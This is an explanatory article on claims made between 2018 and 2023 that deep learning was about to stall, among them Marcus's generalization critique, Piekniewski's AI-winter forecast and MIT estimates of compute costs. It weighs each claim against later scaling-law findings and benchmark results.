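# Claims from 2018 to 2023 that deep learning progress was about to stall

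## What was claimed, and what a stall would mean

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to do a task by learning from data instead of following hand-written rules. The idea is decades old, but it came to dominate artificial intelligence (AI) only after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it to set a new record at naming the objects in photographs. Over the next five years, such networks took the lead in speech recognition and translation and beat human champions at the board game Go. Between the end of 2017 and the spring of 2023, a number of researchers and commentators argued that deep learning was about to stall. They included people outside the field, such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, and people who had helped to build it. Some thought the computers were becoming too expensive, while others thought the networks lacked something that no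 amount of data would supply.

### The terms of the dispute

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer combines the numbers it receives and passes the results on, and the last layer gives an answer, such as "cat". The strengths of the connections between the network's units are called its parameters. In training, an algorithm sets the parameters by comparing the network's output for an example with the right answer and slightly adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for every example in the collection, usually many times.

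The 2012 network AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from about a million labelled photographs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, cited those figures in *Deep Learning* (2018) and worried about photographs unlike any of the million. He was writing about generalization, a network's ability to handle inputs it did not see in training. He divided it into interpolation, which means filling in between known examples, and extrapolation, which means going beyond them.

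Marcus's favourite illustration was his own 1997 experiment, in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers, such as 6 and 14, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, they answered 14. The last binary digit had been 0 in every training example, and the networks kept producing a 0 there. Adding units or layers did not help. He called the cloud of points around the training examples the "training space" and concluded that such networks could not extrapolate beyond it. These networks were tiny even by 2018 standards, so the experiment alone settles little about large ones. Much of the later argument is about whether its lesson applies to them.

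Researchers measure generalization with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to score and compare systems. The best known in 2018 was ImageNet, the collection of photographs that AlexNet became known for classifying. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show whether systems are still improving.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Many developers do not publish this count, so Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) also used a rougher estimate in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, multiplying the number of processors by their speed and by the hours they ran. AlexNet, for example, needed two graphics processors for five to six days.

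The later claims are mostly about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text from what comes before it. When a prediction is bad, training adjusts the network's parameters. Developers then usually add a second stage, described in Communications of the ACM, in which people score the model's replies and further training steers it towards the kind they scored highly. The skeptics had in mind OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

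### From Chollet's remark to Marcus's ten concerns

On 18 December 2017 François Chollet, a Google researcher and the author of Keras, a software library for building neural networks, commented on the problems that deep learning had transformed, vision and speech among them. For most of these, he wrote, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus placed the remark at the head of his paper, which appeared in January 2018, and added that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten concerns:

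1. Networks need thousands, millions or even billions of examples, where a person can pick up a new concept from one definition.
2. What they learn transfers badly. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
3. They treat a sentence as a string of words and have no natural way to represent clauses inside clauses.
4. They can find an answer that a text states outright, but struggle when the reader has to combine sentences or bring in background knowledge.
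5. Their millions of parameters have no labels that a person can read, so it is hard to see why a network gave a particular answer.
6. Researchers seldom build in what is already known. One network learned about falling towers of blocks from raw pixels, without Newton's laws.
7. They pick up correlations and have no built-in notion of cause. Height and vocabulary rise together in children, but growing taller teaches nobody words.
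8. They suit worlds with fixed rules, like Go, better than politics or the economy.
9. They are easy to fool. Lightly defaced stop signs have passed for speed limit signs.
10. They are hard to engineer with, because nobody can guarantee how a network will behave as one part of a larger system.

Nine of the ten headings in the paper contain the words "thus far". Marcus traced many of the problems to the training space. He wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with older methods that work with explicit symbols and rules. He thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can solve unfamiliar problems with human-like flexibility, would need both.

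### The mood of 2018 to 2020

Marcus wrote for researchers and a growing circle of lay readers. Filip Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, reached a much larger public in May of that year. An AI winter is a sharp fall in funding for and interest in AI after disappointed expectations, and Piekniewski, an AI researcher with a blog, thought that one was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later". His main evidence came from self-driving cars and from image recognition, where he saw enormous increases in compute producing very little improvement. He also counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, one of deep learning's best-known promoters, and found that they had dropped from 0.8 a day in 2016 to under 0.3 in 2018, though this is evidence of little beyond Ng's own habits. By October the post had nearly a quarter of a million views, and Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC had picked it up,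 according to Piekniewski (2018) in *AI winter*.

In August 2018, Eleanor Cummins's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, in Popular Science, linked the danger of a winter to driverless cars that were arriving later than their makers had promised. Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) reported that some prominent researchers feared deep learning had drawn effort away from other research, without which AI might never match even a child.

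In December 2019, speakers raised similar doubts on the main stage of NeurIPS, the field's big annual conference. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a leading researcher at Google, compared deep learning to "the dog who caught the car", according to a Wired report quoted by Mind Matters (2019), because it had quickly overcome several old challenges but did not look well suited to many of those that remained. Yoshua Bengio (2019), one of the pioneers of deep learning, asked in his keynote, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, whether it was enough to keep increasing datasets, models and computer speed. His slide read "Still far from human-level AI!" and listed the amount of experience that systems need, their dependence on human labels and their stupid errors. But Bengio still backed deep learning. He credited existing networks with fast, intuitive thinking and made slow, logical thinking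 a goal for future deep learning.

The next month the BBC ran an article asking whether AI was about to enter a winter. In it, Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI in Edinburgh, described "a general feeling of plateau" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *Enterprise Search and the AI Autumn*, 2020). Other researchers in the BBC's *Researchers* thought "winter" was the wrong word, given the billions still being invested, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey preferred "AI autumn". In March seven experts discussed the same question for the website AIhub (2020). All of this is good evidence that respected people had doubts, but weak evidence that progress had slowed, since journalists looking for a downturn chose most of the quotations.

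### Costs, text and explanation

Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president for AI, made a more concrete complaint. At a conference in July 2019 he said that the compute behind the most advanced systems had been growing tenfold every year and that nobody could keep this up. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) quotes his prediction that the growth "will go slower". Early that December he told Wired how much this compute cost. According to Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*, he said a top experiment might then cost a seven-figure sum, and that it could not go to nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that". The headlines were about a wall, but Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019) reported that Pesenti also said in the same interview that "the field is still progressing fast".

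In July 2020, Thompson and colleagues used 1,058 research papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text to estimate how much extra compute had accompanied each gain in performance. They concluded that progress along the same lines was becoming unsustainable, and that researchers would have to make deep learning far more efficient or move to other methods.

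The claims of 2022 and 2023 are about what language models can come to understand. Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus, where he argued that larger models had become more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. That August the magazine Noema published *AI and the limits of language* by Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. They wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. He and Browning objected to training on text alone, but thought neural networks especially good at absorbing the practical know-how that words leave out.

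Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published their essay in the New York Times on 8 March 2023. They granted that ChatGPT and its rivals were marvels of machine learning but described them as "stuck in a prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution" (quoted in Bove, 2023, *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’*). They argued that a mind that explains things must be able to say what is not the case and what could not be the case, while a program that predicts likely words produces only descriptions.

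| Date | Who | Cause named | Failure it implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Chollet | The big gains in vision and speech have already happened | Less improvement for the same effort |
| January 2018 | Marcus | Networks do not generalize outside their training space | No general intelligence from deep learning alone |
| May 2018 | Piekniewski | Far more compute buys little in image recognition; self-driving cars disappoint | A collapse of interest in deep learning |
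| December 2019 | Pesenti, in Mic | The cost of top experiments rises tenfold a year | Experiments that no company can pay for |
| July 2020 | Thompson and colleagues | Small gains in accuracy need very large increases in compute | Progress too expensive to continue without more efficient methods |
| March 2022 | Marcus, in Nautilus | Scale does not bring comprehension, and networks lack symbols | Systems that people cannot trust where errors are costly |
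| August 2022 | Browning and LeCun | Text holds only a small part of human knowledge | Shallow understanding, however long the training |
| March 2023 | Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, in Bove | Programs predict and do not explain | No humanlike reasoning |

Hinton took the opposing view in November 2020, when he told MIT Technology Review that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". Earlier that year, Jared Kaplan and his collaborators at OpenAI had published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data and compute. The formulas implied that larger models would keep improving. Marcus cites both in Nautilus to dispute them. In 2018 Marcus could count Hinton as something of an ally, because Hinton had told Axios the previous summer that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters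 in training.

### Three meanings of "stall"

The people in the table did not all predict the same event. A stall could be any of these:

- Slower progress: systems go on improving, but by less each year than before. A prediction of this sort is a rate claim.
- A final limit: the method never reaches some stated level, however fast it improves in the meantime. This is a ceiling claim.
- A collapse of funding: investors and governments withdraw their money, and an AI winter follows.

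These can come apart. Money can pour in while progress slows, and a method with a low ceiling can climb towards it very quickly.

A stall in funding has the clearest precedents. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* dates the two earlier winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and proposes a test for a third: a fall of at least half in the world's yearly investment in AI. In Britain, public agencies cut their support after James Lighthill's critical report of 1973. In the late 1980s, cheap personal computers destroyed the market for the specialized machines that ran AI programs. Nothing comparable was visible when Pesenti gave his interview. Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70 percent more than the year before, according to *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 article from the education company deeplearning.ai. The article reported little sign of a winter, partly because research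 relied less on government money than it once had and partly because AI products were by then earning revenue. It said a winter could still happen if a bad run of earnings at the big AI companies turned the press, and then the public, against the whole field.

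## The argument from slowing results in image recognition

Piekniewski's forecast of an AI winter was about money and sentiment, but his 2018 post also made a technical argument, under the heading "Deep learning (does not) scale". It generalized from image classification, about which he was largely right, to the whole field.

### How the argument ran

Piekniewski's evidence was a chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published twelve days earlier. OpenAI had estimated the compute used to train well-known systems and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Its researchers thought that more compute led fairly predictably to better performance, but Piekniewski thought the chart indicated "the exact opposite".

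If deep learning scales, he reasoned, a network a thousand times larger than AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters, should be vastly more capable. Yet accuracy had flattened after VGG and ResNet, leading image classifiers of 2014 and 2015, which used about ten times AlexNet's compute. Xception, a later Google design, used about 100 times AlexNet's compute and was only slightly better than its predecessor, Inception. Parameter counts had also fallen. Researchers were getting their gains by tweaking network designs, and a giant AlexNet would not have given them "qualitatively better results".

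He allowed for two exceptions. Translation used all the compute that the search companies could give it, and had arguably improved. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero used even more, but they generated their own training data by playing, which is possible for few real problems. He therefore qualified his claim, writing that extra compute "does not buy much without order of magnitude more data samples", and added that in practice only simulated games could supply that many.

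The data roughly support his claim. OpenAI gave its compute estimates, under the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, VGG and a large ResNet about 0.1 each, and Xception about 5. The later networks therefore used nearer 20 and 860 times AlexNet's compute than 10 and 100 times, though OpenAI trusted its figures only to within a factor of two or three. Its chart shows only compute and dates, so the accuracy half of the argument had to come from elsewhere. *MAPS* (2026), a study that probes vision models, lists the size and top-1 accuracy of standard versions of several of these networks. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which a network's first guess matches the label.

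| Network | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.1 | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 | 71.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 | 69.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 27.2 | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 77.4% |

The results mostly fit the pattern Piekniewski described. GoogLeNet beat AlexNet by 13 points with about a ninth of the parameters, while going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 added 19 million parameters and improved accuracy by 1.2 points. VGG is an exception, with more than twice AlexNet's parameters.

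He did overstate the case in writing that "essentially AlexNet solved ImageNet". The annual ImageNet contest used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the right label is missing from a network's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), AlexNet won in 2012 with an error of 16.4 percent, and the 2017 winner reached 2.25 percent. A trained person's error is about 5 percent. By then there was little room left for improvement, and the organisers retired the contest's classification track.

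### Softer signs

Piekniewski also cited signs of the field's mood besides Andrew Ng's tweets. He thought new papers were "evolutionary", whereas earlier ones had been revolutionary. He also thought that DeepMind had shown nothing breathtaking since AlphaGo Zero and that OpenAI had been rather quiet. He took LeCun's move from running Facebook's AI research to chief AI scientist as a symbolic step down. This is all weak evidence, because AlphaGo Zero was only seven months old and a change of job title has many possible causes.

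In his October update he explained that he had never expected the excitement to fade immediately, since hype lags behind actual developments. That is plausible, but it made the forecast hard to refute, because even the big machine learning conference selling out in minutes, as it did that year, was consistent with a coming winter.

In the update, Piekniewski quoted a better source, Chollet, who knew the field well. Chollet had remarked that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, and that "the rate of progress as I see it is the slowest in 5 years". This implies that each researcher was achieving far less. But Chollet was giving his impression and offered no measure of progress.

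### The premise about photographs

Concluding from slowing ImageNet results that deep learning as a whole was stalling requires assuming that classifying labelled photographs was a fair sample of what the method could do. Piekniewski was not alone in leaving this assumption undefended. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says ImageNet classification became so central to computer vision that it "effectively served as a measure of progress". The paper examines when a better ImageNet score is good evidence of better image classification in general, which already takes some argument. Piekniewski's inference was much broader, covering language, speech and every other use of deep learning.

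He partly recognized the problem, noting in passing that solving ImageNet did not mean solving vision. By the same reasoning, a plateau on ImageNet proves little about text.

Every entrant in the contest trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, which made the designs comparable. Researchers could enlarge their networks as much as they liked, but the rules barred them from using far more data, the one thing Piekniewski himself thought essential.

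### Text without labels

The data he thought only games could supply was available on the web. Language models can be trained without human labels, because training compares each prediction with the text that actually comes next. Researchers call this first, general stage of training pretraining. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, can then adapt the network to a particular job.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in June 2017, made the most of this. For each word, it computes how much weight to give the other words in the passage, and it can do so for many words at once, so many processors can share the work. OpenAI's study of compute lists the transformer in an appendix on results that needed only modest amounts, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than VGG. The study's chart left out the transformer, the most important development of the period, because it covered systems that had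 used a lot of compute for their time. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* later reported that the transformer had surpassed a three-year-old translation system with 61 times less compute.

OpenAI published its first GPT model two weeks after Piekniewski's post, and Google released BERT in the same autumn as Chollet's remark. Both models were transformers pretrained on unlabelled text. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

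GPT-3 had nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet. It was a different kind of network built for a different task, so we can't infer from it whether a giant AlexNet would have been good at recognizing images. But Piekniewski's heading was about deep learning as a whole, and GPT-3, well past his thousandfold mark, could do things its smaller predecessors could not.

### The scaling law

In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had put numbers on what size buys. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Then they measured the loss on text that the models had not seen. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to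 the token that really came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. When they divided the compute in the best way between a bigger model and longer training, the results fitted a simple formula:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and C₀ is a fitted constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days. Because the exponent is 0.05, using ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). At 300 petaflop/s-days the formula gives a loss of about 2.0, so the model typically gave the right token a probability of 13.5 percent. At 3,000 the loss is about 1.78 and the probability about 17 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much.

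These returns are very poor if one expects capability to grow in proportion to size, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote of "diminishing returns with increasing scale". So by Piekniewski's definition, under which a network 1,000 times larger should be roughly 1,000 times as capable, language models do not scale either.

The finding still encouraged people to build bigger models, for two reasons. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of bending at the top, so a laboratory could estimate what a larger model would achieve before training it. A small fall in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability, because text is partly unpredictable and the loss therefore has a floor. If that floor were 1.0, for illustration, a drop from 2.0 to 1.78 would cut the total loss by 11 percent but the reducible part by 22 percent. Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth curve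 to the growth of an economy, which does not show the particular inventions behind it.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) offered no theory of why its scaling law held, and left open whether a lower loss would mean better work on useful tasks. It also expected the trend to end, because its formulas contradicted each other when extended to around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the size of models like GPT-3 to the 2020 paper's advice to put extra compute mainly into more parameters. Researchers at DeepMind revised that advice in 2022 in favour of more data.

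One of their results probably explains the plateau in the ImageNet contest. When they held the data fixed and enlarged only the model, the loss stopped improving and the model began to overfit, learning quirks of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Their experiments were on text, so this is only an analogy, but training ever larger networks on the same 1.2 million photographs also enlarges the model while holding the data fixed.

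### ImageNet after 2018

Image recognition began improving again once researchers trained on photographs from outside ImageNet. In 2018 Facebook researchers pretrained models on billions of Instagram pictures, using the users' hashtags as rough labels. By 2020 the best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was about 88 percent. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported 91.0 percent in *CoCa*, then a record, with a Google model of 2.1 billion parameters. They trained it for five days on 2,048 of Google's own chips, using about three billion labelled images and a noisier collection of captioned web pictures.

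The same model's other results are arguably more striking. Before any fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 86.3 percent by matching pictures to the names of the categories. It also scored 90.2 percent on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool older networks, compared with 77.2 percent for OpenAI's earlier CLIP under the same conditions. Progress was easier to see on tests where scores still had more room to improve.

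The ImageNet record has barely moved since, and it is lower for networks trained without outside data. *ViT-5* (2026) presented 86.0 percent as a new best for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet alone, up from 85.5. After eight years of better designs, such networks had still not matched the accuracy CoCa reached in 2022 before it was fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet examples.

Faulty labels account for some of the remaining gap to 100 percent. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (NeurIPS 2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that one top model made on 20,000 test photographs. There were only 676, because the scoring already accepted any of several labels for a photograph. Five reviewers discussed the doubtful cases. They accepted one prediction of "taxi" only after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and finding the same model of cab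 there. They judged that in 298 of the 676 cases, or 44 percent, the model was right, the picture was unclear or the original label was wrong. This raised the same model's accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 percent. About 40 percent of the remaining 378 mistakes were ones a person would hardly make, such as mistaking dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

A year later, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) used a program to classify the errors of 962 models. A photograph of an ox in front of a barn may be labeled only "ox", so a model that answers "barn" is marked wrong. Missing labels like this accounted for up to 60 percent of a model's top-1 errors. Peychev and colleagues still saw value in top-1 accuracy, because severe errors fell sharply as it rose. At equal accuracy, models with more training data made fewer severe errors.

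Bad labels can explain a flat record at 91 percent, but not the plateau that Piekniewski saw, when standard networks scored in the seventies and still made plenty of real errors. That plateau was real, because bigger networks trained on the same labelled photographs were improving less and less. He was right that more compute would not help much without far more data, but wrong about where that data could be found. Once text and captioned pictures from the web had supplied it, the ImageNet results no longer supported the conclusion that "deep learning does not scale".

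## The argument from the rising cost of computation

Piekniewski thought that extra compute was producing very little progress, whereas Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso, a group led from MIT, thought that it was producing nearly all of it and that the cost would soon become prohibitive. Theirs is the most mathematical of the claims that deep learning was about to stall, and readers can check its premises one by one.

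### Why accuracy is expensive in theory

The theoretical part has two steps, and the first concerns the size of networks. Modern networks are often overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. Noisy Student, the best ImageNet classifier at the time, had 480 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples. If the parameters have to grow in proportion to the examples, doubling the examples also doubles the parameters and so quadruples the compute.

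The second step comes from statistics. As the number of examples n grows, the typical error of an estimate shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. Put together, making a network k times better takes k² times the examples and therefore k⁴ times the compute:

compute ∝ performance^4, where performance is 1 / error

If the compute required grows with the fourth power of the reduction in error, halving the error takes 16 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times. Thompson and colleagues called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and treated it as a lower bound.

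"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" used a simulation to explain why people accept deep learning's heavy use of computation. The task was to predict a quantity from 1,000 variables, of which only ten mattered. A model given exactly those ten needed 15 observations to do well, while a flexible model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500 to match it. Adding a penalty that pushes the weights of useless variables towards zero, which is roughly what training does in a neural network, brought this down to 175. The penalty saved much less compute than data, because the model still had to process every variable. An "expert" model with nine right variables and one wrong one learned quickly but then stopped improving, and with enough data the flexible model overtook it. According to the paper, deep learning works well and needs so much computation for the same reason: it doesn't require anyone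 to know in advance which variables matter.

The first step of the argument fits language models badly, because they usually train on far more tokens than they have parameters. Even so, under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, the computation that language models need rises much faster with improvements in performance than a fourth-power law would predict.

### What the papers reported

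To see how compute and performance had moved together in practice, the group used its 1,058 research papers. Many gave no details of the compute used, so the fits rest on far fewer models. For ImageNet, the group had 51 models with a figure for the operations needed to run one image through the network. Plotting error against compute on logarithmic scales gave a line with a slope of −0.11, which means that compute rises as about the ninth power of performance (1/0.11 ≈ 9), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. At the ninth power, halving the error takes 2^9, or 512, times the compute.

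Compute accounted for 43 percent of the variation in ImageNet performance. The year of publication, used as a stand-in for better algorithms, accounted for another 12 percent. By that estimate, three years of better algorithms improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

The group then repeated the analysis with its rougher, hardware-based estimate of compute. The exponent was roughly 14 for ImageNet, based on only 13 models, and 7.7 for question answering. It was about 50 for object detection, translation and named-entity recognition, which means that enormous increases in hardware had accompanied small improvements.

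The powers of 50 are unreliable because they come from slopes of about −0.02 with a standard error of about 0.01. Slopes one standard error away, −0.03 and −0.01, would give powers of about 33 and 100. The data are good evidence that past improvement took a lot of computation, but they don't show how much the next improvement would take.

### From a curve to a bill

Thompson and colleagues extended the curves anyway, and converted the compute into dollars at the prices of the day. They did this twice, once with the power laws and once with an exponential curve that fitted the data about as well. These are some of their results, with compute in gigaflops (billions of operations):

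| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Target | Compute, power law | Cost in dollars, power law | Cost in dollars, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classification) | 11.5% | 5% | 10^19 | 10^11 | 10^19 |
| MS COCO (object detection) | 46.7% | 30% | 10^23 | 10^15 | 10^21 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering) | 4.6% | 2% | 10^15 | 10^7 | 10^15 |
| CoNLL 2003 (names in text) | 6.5% | 2% | 10^43 | 10^35 | 10^74 |
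| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | 10^23 | 10^15 | 10^22 |

In the ImageNet row, for example, cutting error from 11.5 to 5 percent improves performance by a factor of 2.3. Raising 2.3 to the 14th power gives about 116,000, which corresponds to the paper's multiplier of 10^5. The best system of 2020 had cost about a million dollars to train, so reaching 5 percent would cost about 100 billion dollars.

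*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, says that computation grows with the ninth power of improvement in performance. A few paragraphs away it gives a cost of $100 billion, but that sum matches the 14th power, which the group had fitted to 13 models. The ninth power, their better-supported estimate, gives a multiplier of only 1,800 and a cost of about $2 billion. The fourth power, their theoretical minimum, gives $28 million.

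Some of the targets may also be unreachable with any amount of computation. The translation score, BLEU, measures how closely a machine's sentence matches a human reference, and according to the paper's supplement, even a human translator may not get a perfect score. A perfect translation may therefore miss the target of 30 percent error. Faulty labels in ImageNet cause a milder version of the same problem.

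### How long could spending keep up?

Others had come to similar worries by looking at how quickly compute was growing. OpenAI had estimated that it doubled every 3.4 months, which implies more than elevenfold growth a year. This raised the question of when the money to pay for it would run out.

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, estimated how long the trend could last. Compute per run was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment at the time, at about $10 million. The United States had spent about 1 percent of a year's output on the Manhattan Project. The same share in 2018 would have been $200 billion, which the largest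 experiment would cost in five or six years if the trend continued. A private company able to spend $20 billion could keep up for about four years. If special hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. These estimates gave Carey his range of 3.5 to 10 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a committee of Congress that he expected the growth to continue for five years with existing technology, a prediction Carey called bold.

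Carey thought the trend in compute might well pass the amount needed to simulate 18 years of human brain activity before the trend ended. He did not predict that AI's abilities would stall.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, redid the calculation in *AI and Compute* (2022), using GPT-3 as a reference point. They priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450 on Google's cloud, which meant GPT-3 cost at least $1.65 million to train, though they thought $4.6 million more likely. On OpenAI's trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would cost over $450 million. The cost would pass the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. Even if cheaper chips doubled the compute available per dollar every two years, faster than in the past decade, the last date would move only to May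 2027.

Besides cost, Lohn and Musser saw a limit in the supply of chips. They estimated that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. Engineering was another limit, because large models no longer fit on one chip. Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter language model from 2021, ran on 4,480 processors. Each copy of it took up 280 of them, and the processors had to keep passing results to each other. Lohn and Musser thought this traffic was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, and suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on the trend line.

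Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would end. In a 2024 talk that drew on a longer record, Manso gave a doubling time of about six months since 2010. Gill (2024) summarized the talk for a computing research association in *CCC @ AAAS*. That rate is fourfold growth a year instead of elevenfold, which is still extremely fast but much more affordable. Progress did not stall when the old trend ended, and Lohn and Musser had not claimed that it would. They expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and less on size.

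### The projections against later results

Object detection is a clean test of the cost table because the table's projection for it was so extreme. In the MS COCO benchmark, a system must draw a box around each object in a photograph and name the object. The score, box AP, is the system's precision averaged over ten increasingly strict requirements for how closely its boxes must overlap those drawn by people. The best system in the 2020 paper scored 53.3, and the paper counted the remaining 46.7 points as error.

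In 2023 a detector called Co-DETR scored 66.0, leaving an error of 34. On the fitted curve, with its power of 50, this improvement should have taken about eight million times the compute used in 2020 and cost several trillion dollars. Nobody has spent close to that on any model. Co-DETR's best version used an image network of about 300 million parameters, smaller than Noisy Student. Researchers had found better designs and had first trained the network on other image collections. The curve related performance to compute alone, so it accounted for neither change.

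The forecast for ImageNet was more accurate. CoCa set a record in 2022 with an error of 9 percent. Reducing the error to that level from 11.5 percent would take nine times the compute on the ninth-power curve and about 31 times on the 14th-power curve. Noisy Student had trained for six days on about 1,000 chips. CoCa trained for five days on twice as many chips, each roughly twice as fast, so it used about four times the compute. The curves therefore overestimated the compute needed by a factor of roughly two to eight.

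The 5 percent target has not been met. In 2021 the group noted that it would be met by 2025 if recent gains continued at the same rate, and in his 2024 talk Manso gave the date as 2026. Neither date was a prediction, because Manso argued that the necessary compute would not be available. Bad labels and the field's move to other problems explain some of the shortfall, so the shortfall is only weak evidence that cost was the obstacle.

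### Who paid

The cost argument assumes that better performance requires steeply more compute and that nobody will pay for it. Research on language models confirmed the first premise and found the requirement to be even steeper. The second premise seemed plausible in 2019, when Pesenti said that nobody could afford a nine-figure experiment, but it was wrong within four years. In April 2023, when asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more.

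GPT-4's high training cost fit a longer trend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counted hardware, energy and staff, and found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95 percent interval 2.0 to 3.1), or roughly a thousandfold over eight years. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, found growth of about 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or threefold, from 2009 to mid-2022.

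These rates explain why spending kept growing for longer than Carey predicted. He estimated that costs were growing five- to eightfold a year. At 2.4-fold a year, an experiment's cost would take nearly nine years to rise from $10 million in 2018 to $20 billion, and more than eleven to reach $200 billion. His ceilings may still be real, but the industry would take much longer to reach them at the slower rate.

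*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used OpenAI's tax filings and other estimates to reconstruct its compute for research and training, which grew at a roughly constant exponential rate between 2018 and 2025. OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in the press, imply similar growth until about 2028 and slower growth after that.

Companies paid partly because a general language model can serve a great many customers at once and, with some further training, do jobs that its makers never planned for. The 2021 article described a European supermarket chain that had built a deep learning system to predict which products would sell. The system worked markedly better than the old method, but executives dropped it because training and running it would cost too much. A supermarket can spread such a cost only over its own sales. Lohn and Musser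 anticipated the advantage of general models when they pointed out that the investment in a very large model can be shared. Manso said in his talk that training accounts for only about 10 percent of the cost of such models and deployment for the rest. If he is right, a company that can sell enough use of a model to cover the cost of running it needs only a modest margin to pay for the training too.

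As the skeptics foresaw, the cost did narrow the field. Gill quotes Manso's warning that the power would end up with "just a handful of massive tech companies". Lohn and Musser shared this concern and asked governments to help researchers without multi-million-dollar budgets get access to the largest models.

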